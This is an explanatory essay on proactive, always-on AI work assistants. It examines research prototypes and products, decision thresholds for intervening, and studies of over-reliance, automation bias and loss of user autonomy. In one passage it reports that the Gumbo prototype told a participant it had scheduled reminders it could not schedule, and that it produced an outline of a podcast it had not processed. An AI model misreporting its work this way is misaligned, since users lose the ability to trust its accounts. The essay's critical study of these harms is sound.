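# Always-on AI assistants that anticipate a person's needs at work: over-reliance and loss of autonomy

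## What always-on assistants do and why they worry people

An always-on assistant is an AI system that continuously observes a person's work and can help without being asked. It reads the person's email, calendar, files or screen, infers what they are doing and what they want, and then proposes tasks or carries them out. An ordinary chatbot gives only requested help, while an always-on assistant also gives anticipatory help, which it provides unasked because it predicts a need. For example, it might draft a reply to an email before the user has opened the email.

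Three large companies released such assistants to the public in the autumn of 2026: Meta (Muse), OpenAI (Dots) and Anthropic (Duet). A year earlier, OpenAI had tried a milder version, ChatGPT Pulse, which gave users a daily set of updates based largely on their past chats. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) presented it as a way to help newcomers to chatbots, who often do not know what to type. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, argued for going further in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. An assistant that starts by itself does not need people to give specific instructions or know what the AI can do, both of which, she pointed out, a chat window still requires.

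Simo also likened these products to the personal assistants that wealthy people have long employed, Axios reported. The comparison explains much of the appeal, since a good human assistant is valuable largely for catching things the employer never mentioned. It also suggests the risk, since an employer with an excellent secretary can lose track of their own diary and may not notice until the secretary is away.

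It is hard to tell from direct evidence whether anything similar happens with software, because the products are only months old. Most of the relevant research is about chatbots that people use on request, or older automation such as autopilots, and it only partly applies to always-on assistants.

### The working cycle

An always-on assistant repeatedly observes, updates its user model, predicts a need, decides whether to step in, offers or provides help, and learns from the response. Suppose a freelance designer has delivered a logo, and on Monday the client emails to say the final files are perfect. By Friday the designer, busy with another job, has not sent an invoice.

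The designer has connected her inbox, calendar and bookkeeping app, so the assistant has a record of the client's message and no record of an invoice after it. A missing invoice is easy for a person to overlook, because nothing arrives in the inbox on Friday to point it out. A person would notice only if they expected there to be an invoice by now.

The expectation comes from the user model, the assistant's stored picture of a person's habits, goals and preferences. For the designer, it might contain entries such as "usually invoices within two days of approval" and "charges a fixed fee for logos". She never typed these in; the assistant guessed them from her past behaviour, and some of the guesses will be wrong.

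The assistant uses the model and the new observation to predict that the designer needs to send a bill she has probably forgotten. But she and the client may have agreed to put the logo and a later brochure on one bill, during a phone call the assistant has no access to. The assistant then has to decide whether its prediction is good enough to justify an interruption, and whether Friday afternoon is the right time for one.

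If the assistant does step in, it can either offer help or provide it. Offering means proposing the help and waiting for a yes, for instance by asking whether to draft the missing invoice. Providing means acting straight away, so that the designer finds the finished draft in her outbox or learns that the invoice has been sent. Many products combine the two with an approval step, where the assistant must stop until the user agrees. An assistant that drafts the invoice unasked but needs a yes before sending it has provided the draft and offered to send it. It has already chosen the amount, the wording and when to bill before the designer decides whether to approve.

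The assistant then updates its user model with her response. If she deletes the draft, the assistant has to infer whether the invoice was wrong, the moment was bad, or she dislikes this sort of help altogether. Acceptance is ambiguous too. If she presses "send" without remembering the phone call, the assistant will record a success and become slightly more likely to do the same next time.

In this example, the assistant takes the initiative, meaning it notices that something should be done and starts it. With a chatbot, the designer would have noticed the missing invoice herself and then asked for help writing it. Delegation, which means handing a task or authority over it to the assistant, also changes. People ordinarily delegate a task they know about, but the designer delegated in bulk when she connected her inbox, before this task existed.

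### Gumbo: from screenshots to suggestions

The companies say little about how their user models work, but Gumbo, a research prototype from Stanford, is much more open to inspection. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes how this assistant learns about its user by watching the screen.

When the user types or clicks, Gumbo captures a screenshot, and an AI model that can read images transcribes what is on the screen and what the user did. A filter is meant to drop material the user would not expect the system to keep, such as banking passwords. A language model turns the rest into short statements about the user in plain English, which Shaikh and colleagues call propositions. Each proposition has a confidence score and a score for how quickly it goes out of date. For example, after one of the researchers looked at a wedding invitation,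 the system could record with full confidence that the user had an invitation to a friend's wedding, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they needed to buy or rent a suit.

New propositions also change old ones. In one example, the model already contained the proposition that the user occasionally looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then recorded, also at 6, that the user was sending such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It merged the two into the proposition that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and raised the confidence to 10. That is a large step from a couple of observed acts to a settled trait. Gumbo at least lets users view, edit or delete propositions.

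Gumbo generates five candidate suggestions for every new proposition. It discards repeats, weighs the likely benefit of each remaining suggestion against the disruption of interrupting the user, and shows at most one a minute. If it has the tools and the action would have no irreversible effects, it does the work first and presents the result. For example, it looks up places that rent suits but does not order the suit. The user can respond with a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a written comment, which Gumbo treats as further observations.

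Shaikh and colleagues first tested the user model alone. Eighteen people each gave it their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the propositions it produced. They rated 76% of the sample accurate, including every proposition with the highest confidence score. One participant, however, found that the model had mistaken a phishing email for a sign of their interests.

The trial of the full assistant was much smaller. The university's ethics board allowed no more than five participants, and the researchers recruited them from among their acquaintances and acquaintances of acquaintances. Participants used Gumbo for four days, after it had run silently on their computers for 24 hours to build its model. They rated a quarter of its suggestions as strong or excellent (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale), and two of the five wanted to keep it.

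The best suggestions met needs that participants had not voiced. One participant, a researcher, tends to open a blank document and sketch how a new idea relates to their own work. Gumbo produced such an outline unprompted, in the right file format, for a framework the participant had been reading about. For another participant, it wrote a moving plan that accounted for the roommate, budget and move-in date. Some suggestions were also restrained. Gumbo's user model for a third participant included their enjoyment of planning trips, and Gumbo offered a few honeymoon ideas without planning the itinerary.

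Participants judged that about 21% of Gumbo's suggestions were on the right track but poorly executed. Gumbo told one participant it had scheduled reminders when it had no access to the computer's notifications. It also offered help with things people had already finished or were finishing. Another participant had long put off listening to a podcast episode. Gumbo wrote an outline linking the episode to their research without having processed the episode, and the participant called the connections "total garbage". The outline still got them to listen, and they worked on the topic for hours afterwards. They said they almost preferred the outline that way because it left the thinking to them.

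When Gumbo built its user model from screenshots, participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions correct, but the model's confidence scores were a poor guide to which ones to trust. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (counted as 1 or 0), was 0.28. Lower is better, and assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every statement would score 0.25. Shaikh and colleagues describe the model as calibrated and attribute the error to underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence.

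A four-day trial with five people and no comparison group can show that the design works and that some people like it. The trial did not measure whether participants checked Gumbo's output, or how they worked after they no longer had it. Gumbo's language models were also far weaker than those of late 2026, so the rate of botched execution is probably out of date.

### Dots, Muse and Duet

The three commercial assistants work mainly from connected accounts and past conversations, while Gumbo works from the user's screen. At least one of the commercial assistants also has many more users than a research trial.

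Muse launched first, on 8 September 2026, for adults in the United States. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that proactively helps with people's goals. It runs on a dedicated computer in the cloud, and users message it in its own app or through WhatsApp. They choose which apps it connects to and whether it may only read their email or also send it. According to Meta, it remembers details a person mentioned once, makes suggestions unprompted, and asks before it sends an email or buys something. Much of what it does still begins with a request or a stated goal. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email and calendar on command. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, goes further in an essay quoted in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*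 (2026), promising everyone an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf" on their career, health, finances and relationships.

On 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day (Shao, 2026, *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet*). OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published comparable figures.

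OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September and calls them "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot works from a dedicated cloud computer with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. It can also monitor ongoing work and suggest or complete the next steps. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot begins with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user, then learns how the user likes to work. OpenAI states its aim most openly on the Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), which says users will feel the real value of a dot when work arrives before they have thought of asking for it and looks as if they had finished it themselves.

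On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots are on by default for organisations with ChatGPT Enterprise unless an administrator opts out, so employees can have access to one before they have thought about it.

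An always-on assistant may need very little from its user. Ortiz (2026), a technology reporter who had been sceptical of AI agents, describes in *Dots opens up* how she or he set up a dot on a phone almost at random and, without entering anything further, received notifications about things it had flagged. The notifications "honestly amazed" Ortiz, who also wrote that OpenAI was giving companies free access in the hope that they would "become hooked". This is one person's impression, but it comes from actual use of an always-on assistant, and published accounts of such use are still rare.

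Duet is the newest and the most focused on work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced it on 21 October as a research preview for professionals and small business owners, with a waitlist that started with paying subscribers in the US. Every morning it sends a short brief on the most important items across the user's connected apps. During the day it monitors those apps and messages the user when something needs attention. It can also take on assigned tasks, such as building a sales forecast, and Anthropic says that it checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Shao mentions that Duet can look through connected accounts for unpaid invoices and draft reminders without waiting for a prompt, which is very close to the designer's case.

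"Always-on" slightly overstates how often Duet runs. It checks accounts every few hours, because constant checking would soon exhaust the user's allowance, whereas Gumbo responded to individual clicks. The difference hardly matters for an invoice, but it matters a good deal for a paragraph that someone is still writing. As computing gets cheaper, commercial products may well move closer to Gumbo's approach.

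### Clippy and the debate of the 1990s

People have been building assistants that anticipate users' needs, and arguing about them, since at least the 1990s. Microsoft Office 97 included an animated paperclip, known as Clippy, that offered help when it detected certain patterns. If someone typed "Dear" at the top of a page, for example, it offered to help write a letter. Clippy used a simplified part of the user-modelling research led by Eric Horvitz, one of Gumbo's authors. Many users found it maddening, and Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. In the same year that Clippy appeared, the computer scientists Pattie Maes of MIT and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland publicly debated software agents. Maes argued that computing was becoming too large and changeable for people to operate every step by hand, and that programs that learned a person's habits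 and acted on their own initiative could take over some of the work. Shneiderman wanted people to work directly on visible objects, with actions they could predict and undo, so that they would feel in command of the result and responsible for it. Maes agreed that users must be able to stay in control, but the two still disagreed about whether someone who no longer starts the actions really controls them.

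Clippy was wrong so often that people ignored it and nobody lost a skill by using it, so it was never a serious test of whether people come to rely too much on an assistant. But when an assistant is right most of the time, its users have good reason to stop checking its work closely.

### The worry as an argument

People who distrust always-on assistants usually raise several concerns at once, separated below into six premises. The first follows almost directly from what these products are for. The next four are claims about what happens to people and their work, so evidence can count for or against each, and any one could be false even if the others are true. The sixth depends on both the facts and what autonomy is.

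1. **The assistant takes over noticing and starting.** The initiative passes from the user to the software. The designer no longer keeps track of which jobs she has billed, because a message comes when one is missing.

2. **Users check unasked help too little.** This is a claim about over-reliance, which means accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong or unsuitable and checking would have shown this. The designer sends the draft invoice although a moment's thought would have brought back the phone call. Someone who asks for help has at least formed some idea of what a good answer would look like. Someone who receives it unasked may have formed none.

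3. **Repeated use weakens unaided ability.** The end point is dependence, a state in which a person can no longer do the work well without the assistant, or will no longer try. After two years of prompts the designer may have no working habit of billing left, and may not discover this until the service fails or its price goes up.

4. **Anticipatory help displaces deliberation.** Deliberation is a person's own thinking about what to do, how to frame it and why. Whether to bill a struggling client today, or to wait a month and keep the goodwill, is a real question. A finished invoice in the outbox makes it easy never to ask it.

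5. **Observation and the user model give others a say over the work.** The company that builds the assistant influences what counts as urgent. An employer may decide what it connects to. Even a stranger can get in: when Shaikh and colleagues tested their user model on people's emails, a phishing message changed what it recorded about one participant.

6. **Together these effects reduce autonomy, even for someone who opted in.** Autonomy here means governing one's own actions by goals and reasons that are one's own. The obvious reply is that the designer chose the assistant, likes it and can switch it off. Those who press the argument answer that she agreed to help with her invoices, on a particular day, with her habits and judgement as they then were. She did not agree to a slow change in what she notices, what she can do and whose priorities fill her morning, and by the time she might want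 to reconsider, the judgement she would need for it may be part of what has changed.

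## Who decides when help is needed

An assistant that drafts a missing invoice on a Friday afternoon shows initiative, because it detects that something needs doing and starts it. It also shows some autonomy of execution, which is how far software carries a task before a person has to step in. This autonomy is a property of the software and is distinct from the designer's control over her own work.

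A system can act without being asked and still do very little. A smoke alarm goes off by itself but only makes a noise, and an assistant that only sent the designer a list of unbilled jobs every Friday would be similar. In contrast, a coding agent often starts only when a programmer gives it an instruction, but then writes and tests code for hours.

Researchers often put both properties on a single scale. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) describes a common one with three levels. Reactive systems wait for a command. Proactive systems alert or recommend without being asked but leave the action to the user. Autonomous systems act without confirmation. The coding agent does not fit clearly on this scale, because it acts for hours without confirmation but never starts on its own.

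The companies' assurances are mostly about the actions their assistants take. Meta, for example, says Muse asks before it sends an email. This approval step limits what Muse can do, but by the time the user sees the request, the software has already chosen which email deserves attention. Approval steps therefore do little to address the worry that people will stop noticing what needs doing.

### Horvitz's rule

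The standard account of when software should step in is Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. It describes LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email and calendar software. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, based on what it had learned from about 1,000 sample messages.

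The user either wants help or does not, and the software either steps in or stays out, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The software chooses the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of that option's two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The calculation comes down to two quantities. Let *b* be the benefit of help the user wants, compared with no help. Let *c* be the cost of help the user does not want, compared with no interruption. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, stepping in gains *b* with probability *p* and loses *c* with probability 1 − *p*. It is worthwhile when

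*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*c* + *b*).

Suppose reminding the designer about a bill she has forgotten is worth 3 units to her, and a needless message does her 2 units of harm. The threshold is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, so the assistant should speak up whenever it is more than 40% sure that she has forgotten. It will sometimes interrupt her when she probably does not want it to, which is reasonable because an unpaid bill hurts her more than a needless message does.

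The threshold depends on circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is deep in another task. If the designer is racing to finish a different client's brochure and that harm rises from 2 to 6, the threshold rises to 0.67. Being in a hurry can also lower the threshold, because a rushed person loses more when they want help and don't get it.

LookOut could also ask the designer first. Asking does less harm than acting when she does not want help, but it is also less useful when she does, because she still has to answer. If asking is worth 2 when she wants help and −0.5 when she does not, the best policy is to do nothing when the probability that she wants help is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.6, and act without asking when it is above 0.6.

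Giving the assistant the option to ask lowered the confidence it needed before speaking up from 40% to 20%. The option makes the software more cautious about carrying out tasks but more willing to step in. A product that always asks permission could therefore interrupt people more often than one that acts without asking, and do more of the work of noticing when they need help.

### Whose costs count

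The formula works with any values of *b* and *c*, whoever chooses them, but different choices produce very different assistants. Horvitz based them on value to the user, and LookOut let users change the utilities or set the thresholds themselves.

Each time the assistant catches a missing invoice, the designer gets a little less practice at catching one herself. Suppose this lost practice does her 1 unit of harm per intervention, whether or not she wanted the help. The benefit of wanted help then falls from 3 to 2 and the harm of unwanted help rises from 2 to 3, so the threshold becomes 0.6.

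We can now set aside the harm to learning and assume that the vendor gains 1 unit from every intervention, perhaps because people who see the assistant working are more likely to keep paying for it. If the software counts this gain, *b* becomes 4, *c* becomes 1, and the threshold drops to 0.2.

| What the rule counts | *b* | *c* | Step in when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's immediate benefit and annoyance | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
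| The same, plus a learning cost of 1 each time | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The immediate effects, plus a vendor gain of 1 each time | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

If the assistant estimates a 50% chance that the designer wants help, it should stay quiet under the second row and offer help under the other two. All three versions have the same information and predict her needs equally well. They differ only in whose gains and losses they count, and over what period.

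These numbers are illustrative, not evidence that Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic favours its own interests in this way. But a company could overlook the effect on users' learning without meaning any harm. An annoyed user dismisses a message straight away, which the software can learn from. A user who is slowly losing the habit of checking their own invoices gives no such signal, and may well press "accept" more often. An assistant that learns from clicks will therefore tend to adjust for annoyance but not for lost practice.

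How much learning a person loses by getting help also varies between tasks. The designer loses almost none when the assistant does a chore she has no wish to be good at, and some help could teach her more than she would learn by working alone. A single threshold for offering help would be wrong for much of a person's work.

The probability *p* is also uncertain, partly because it is unclear what counts as wanting help. LookOut recorded an email as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. It treated starting the job oneself as a sign that one would have liked help with it. Often that was true, but some people like to do their own scheduling.

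Asking people when they want help may not be more reliable. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary work emails and asked which one they would rather have AI draft. Across 750 choices, people favoured help with emails that took more effort to write, and urgency made no measurable difference. Yet when they ranked their reasons afterwards, they put urgency first.

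Urgency and effort had nearly equal average ranks (2.06 and 2.18 out of 4), so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call this a complete inversion. The practical difference was also modest. A rule based on people's choices predicted 61% of those choices correctly, and a rule based on their stated reasons predicted 58%. Neither rule comes close to reliably predicting what someone wants. Users may set their own thresholds badly, but software that watches them may not do much better.

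### Unasked help as a slight

An unwanted message takes a few seconds to close, and it can also suggest that the user is not up to the job. Harari and Amir (2025) studied this effect in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. Psychologists use the term self-threat for an event that challenges a person's sense of being competent and independent.

Harari and Amir ran two experiments with full-time workers in the United States. Participants read a short scenario in which they were preparing a client presentation and received help, then rated the experience on seven-point scales. The items measuring self-threat included "makes me question my competence". In the first experiment, with 761 people, either ChatGPT or a colleague helped, either when asked or unasked. The second, with 571 people, used only an AI add-on for PowerPoint, which helped when asked, offered to help, or helped without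 being asked.

| Scenario | Self-threat (1–7) | Willingness to accept (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | |
| Colleague, on request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT, on request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| **Experiment 2** | | |
| AI add-on, on request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| AI add-on, offering | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| AI add-on, providing | 2.84 | 5.08 |

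People found unasked help more threatening than requested help in both experiments, and they were less willing to accept it. The effect also occurred when the help came from a human colleague, Taylor. Taylor's unasked help was about as threatening as ChatGPT's, but the difference in threat between unasked and requested help was larger for Taylor, because people were quite comfortable asking a colleague for help and less comfortable asking ChatGPT.

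Offering help was no less threatening than providing it. The scores, 2.93 and 2.84, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. This counts against the common view that software only has to ask first. People may feel slighted because the software takes the initiative, since "Let me help you with this" implies that the person needs help even if the software then asks permission.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because only one of the AIs had already produced something. The AI that offered help asked participants to upload their data, while the AI that provided help said it "took the liberty" and gave them a finished draft. The draft's usefulness may have made up for the AI not asking first. A fairer test would give everyone the same draft and vary only whether they had to approve it.

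The effects were also small. In the first experiment, whether AI help was requested explained less than 1% of the variation in self-threat, and in the second, the type of help explained about 2%. Average willingness stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The participants seem to have been slightly put off, but most would probably have taken the help anyway.

Similarly, when Ghosh and colleagues showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI, participants generally felt more ownership of the work and found it more meaningful when the AI was less proactive or less competent. If this carries over to real jobs, improving the assistant will not remove the discomfort and might add to it.

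Both studies asked people to imagine working with an AI, and people are not always good at predicting their reactions. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) reports a trial of actual writing software. One participant felt that "my territory was invaded" by unsolicited ideas about themes but appreciated unsolicited suggestions about phrasing. That participant's reaction depended on which part of the work the software touched. Harari and Amir's scenarios could not detect this difference because they used a single presentation task.

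### Getting the moment right

Horvitz had already noticed that help people don't want now can be welcome a few seconds later. Users took longer to read long emails before they opened the calendar, so his assistant, LookOut, waited longer before offering help. More recent experiments have tested the timing of help with working assistants.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied how 15 developers used a feature called ProAIDE over five days. ProAIDE tracked what they did in a code editor and suggested improvements to their code. The software company JetBrains makes the editor and supported the research. Of the studies here, this one is the closest to an always-on assistant in ordinary work, because the developers worked on their own projects.

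ProAIDE offered suggestions 229 times, at three kinds of moment. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that followed a commit (a recorded set of finished changes) and 46% of those that followed an ambiguous instruction to the editor's AI. When they had just rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and actively dismissed 62%. One developer said the suggestions after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement".

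People can open a suggestion without accepting it, so these figures show only that they were willing to look. The gap between 52% and 46% is too small to mean much, since only 35 of the interventions followed an ambiguous instruction. The poor result after a rejected edit is more convincing, and it is easy to understand because the AI is offering more help to a developer who has just turned it down.

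ProAIDE's best moment to offer help was after a commit, a visible event that usually means someone has finished a piece of work. The software offered a review after every commit, so it did not need a detailed user model to find that moment. Finding the right moment may be harder in other jobs. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) argues that, for help with higher-level thinking, events such as a pause or an edit may not reveal whether a writer needs anything. A writer who has stopped typing might be stuck or might be about to have a good idea.

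Only 27% of the developers rated ProAIDE's suggestions as reliable, although 66% thought it helped them finish tasks faster. Active use fell from 18 machines on the first day to 8 by the fifth. Kuo and colleagues emphasise that engagement rates stayed stable over the five days, but this could partly be because the people who found ProAIDE annoying had stopped using it.

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) tried to use physical signals to detect when people needed help. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while electrodes on two fingers measured their skin's electrical activity, which rises with mental strain, and software tracked hesitation in their mouse movements. When the estimated strain passed a threshold, the software displayed a message offering help. Participants who accepted could select any words in the question for a language model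 to explain.

The threshold started the same for everyone and changed after each question. If someone got a question wrong without an offer of help, the threshold dropped by four steps, so that help would come sooner next time. If they declined help and got the answer right, it rose by four. Accepting help always lowered the threshold, making further offers more likely, even if the person then got the question wrong.

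Participants got 41% of questions right in an opening round without this help, and 62% with the adaptive timing. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that changed the threshold at random, where accuracy was 55%, and one that deliberately moved it in the wrong direction, where accuracy was 51%. So about two-thirds of the 21-point improvement was also seen with random changes, and some of the improvement may reflect practice, because the opening round always came first.

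The remaining seven points may not be due to timing alone. People may have done better with the adaptive version because they took more help. It offered help on about 14 of every 20 questions, and people accepted it about 10 times, compared with six or seven times in the other versions. The software also knew the correct answers and used them to adjust its threshold. An assistant at work has no answer key for checking whether the designer's decision to delay an invoice was a mistake.

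The participants' reactions are more informative about dependence. Thirty of the 32 did not find the help disruptive. Twenty-two favoured letting the system help without being asked, while three wanted more control. One compared the system to someone offering water to a thirsty person.

Some participants also began to wait for the AI's help. One said "I kept waiting for it" about a round in which help came less often, and another was frustrated when it did not come. A third said they relaxed in one round because the AI would help anyway. During an experiment that lasted about an hour, these participants had started to leave it to the software to notice when they were stuck.

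Liu and colleagues gave participants different amounts of help in different rounds, so it is hard to tell how much participants liked the help and how much they liked not having to ask for it. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, kept the help constant. Sixty-six people solved sliding-block puzzles in three equal groups. One group pressed a button when they wanted the software to make some moves. Another decided in advance how long they could be idle before the software made moves for them. The last group had no help.

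Each puzzle came with a budget, and the software charged for every move. Both groups with help performed about equally well and used it about as much. But the people whose help arrived automatically thought more highly of the AI, even though they ended with less money, on average, than the group that worked alone. People can evidently enjoy help that starts by itself without gaining anything measurable from it.

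The group with automatic help was also idle for longer before the help arrived, about 7 seconds compared with 5 for the people who pressed a button. Luo and colleagues interpret idle time as thinking, but judging by the timings, it could equally have been waiting, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. These users had at least chosen the trigger themselves, so they had more of the initiative than people whose assistant acts on its own guesses.

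### Does unwelcome help limit dependence?

Harari and Amir's results are somewhat reassuring. If unrequested help makes people feel less competent, they may decline it or switch the assistant off, which would keep them from becoming dependent on it. This is roughly why Clippy's users didn't become dependent on Clippy. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is unreliable, because most of their participants liked unrequested help and some adjusted to it almost immediately.

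The two findings are compatible because the tasks were so different. The client presentation in Harari and Amir's study could affect a person's professional reputation, whereas Liu and colleagues asked questions such as how a turbocharger works, which matter little to most people's sense of self. Liu and colleagues' participants also experienced the help and could see that it was useful, while Harari and Amir's had to judge an imaginary helper from a few lines of text.

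*Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), a survey of students about AI tutors that follow their work, found that students were less willing to accept such a tutor if they expected its interruptions to be annoying, and more willing if they thought it would adapt to them. Concerns about autonomy had no clear link with acceptance once the other attitudes were taken into account. If people at work are similar, better timing will remove much of their resistance without addressing the loss of control that some of them worry about.

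Better timing would also help people who do not realise they need help, since a system that waits for requests does nothing for them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on online surveys in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations, even though many had misunderstood the questions. Professionals have more reason to ask than survey respondents do, but they cannot ask about something they have forgotten, such as the designer's invoice on a busy Friday.

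People may find unrequested help easier to turn down than help they asked for. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* suggests that writers felt free to reject it because they had put no effort into a prompt. Someone who has spent ten minutes explaining what they want may be reluctant to discard the answer. This is still a hypothesis, but it could plausibly explain why some people might feel more in control with an assistant that starts by itself.

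These experiments cannot settle how the two effects balance out over time. An imaginary scenario can measure how much an unexpected offer bothers people at first, but not whether that feeling fades over weeks or builds until they turn the assistant off. An hour-long session can show people waiting for help, but not whether they would still wait when the answer matters to their job. ProAIDE's five days are better, but still short compared with the months over which someone might lose a working habit. None of these studies took the help away afterwards to see how people managed without it. Doing so would require giving some people an assistant that offers help unprompted and others the same assistant only on request, for months, and then testing both groups without it.

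Until someone runs such a trial, dependence is most likely to be found among the users who object least to the help and in the tasks they object least to giving up. Users who dislike the interruptions will tend to leave, as some of ProAIDE's may have done, leaving those who like the help. The same person can also want to keep one task and be happy to hand over another. A designer who resents unsolicited ideas for a logo might gladly let the assistant handle invoices, and would then be more likely to stop noticing missing invoices than to stop designing logos.

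## Over-reliance on help that arrives unasked

If the designer sends the drafted invoice without remembering the phone call, she has over-relied on her assistant, because she would have seen that the draft was wrong if she had thought for a moment. If the client had instead changed the plan that morning without telling anyone, sending the invoice would have been bad luck rather than over-reliance.

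*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is a state of mind. The designer might distrust the assistant and still send its draft because she wants to go home, or trust it and read every line anyway. She could use it fifty times a day without over-relying on it, if the drafts are right or she catches the wrong ones. Her reliance is justified when the assistant is accurate enough, given the stakes, that closer checking would not be worth the effort.

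Dependence concerns how a person would manage without the assistant, and it can occur separately from over-reliance. A new user can over-rely on the first day with all her skills intact, and someone who would no longer bother to write an invoice unaided might still check each one carefully. People also make the opposite mistake to over-reliance and reject correct help, which researchers call under-reliance or disuse.

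### Lessons from older automation

Psychologists studied these problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. They use the term "automation bias" when people follow a system's wrong advice or miss something because the system did not flag it. Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a system less closely because it usually works.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced events they had to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate.

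In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed how reliability contributes to over-reliance. Their participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it kept changing. When they had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures. Complacency therefore seems to depend heavily on being busy with something else, as people using an always-on assistant normally are.

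Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation left operators to watch processes that rarely went wrong, and people cannot watch a display closely for much more than half an hour when little happens on it. Yet operators mattered most in the unusual cases that the automation could not handle.

The events the students missed are especially relevant to an assistant that is supposed to notice things for the user. If Duet's morning brief leaves out a contract deadline, the user sees no wrong statement to question or draft to reject. An approval step does not help either, because there is nothing to approve. Most recent experiments test whether people catch wrong output, so the evidence about missed events comes mainly from studies of older automation.

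### Counting the errors

Suppose the designer's assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right, and she responds as follows.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right suggestions | 88 | 2 |
| 10 wrong suggestions | 8 | 2 |

She decides correctly 90 times, by accepting 88 right suggestions and rejecting 2 wrong ones. She would also have been correct 90 times if she had accepted everything without looking, because she rejects 2 right suggestions as well. She misses 80% of the errors. Her checking may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong invoice does more damage than rejecting a good one.

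A worker's 96% acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 90% of an assistant's suggestions if 90% were correct. The relevant measure is the share of wrong suggestions she accepts, but companies can seldom calculate it from usage records because they would need to know which suggestions were wrong.

Even the 80% may overstate the assistant's influence, since people also make mistakes without AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, used a control group to account for this. When an AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors also got the answer wrong 66% of the time, and people recruited online 75.5% of the time. Participants who saw no AI suggestions made some of the same mistakes, but significantly fewer. If the designer would have made five of her eight mistakes without the assistant, it is responsible for only the other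 three.

### Seeing the answer first

People who get an answer unasked may have none of their own to compare it with. A 2026 study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, hints that this matters. In it, 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's prediction. When the two answers differed, people with the least confidence in their own switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for people with the most confidence. Everyone in the study had formed some answer, so it is only a guess that people with none would behave like the least confident.

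Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge differently when they see an AI's rating before making their own. They had 150 people read witness statements about three crimes and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave ratings that fitted the statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first.

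The order had the opposite effect when the AI was right. 63% of people who saw its ratings first judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of people who judged first.

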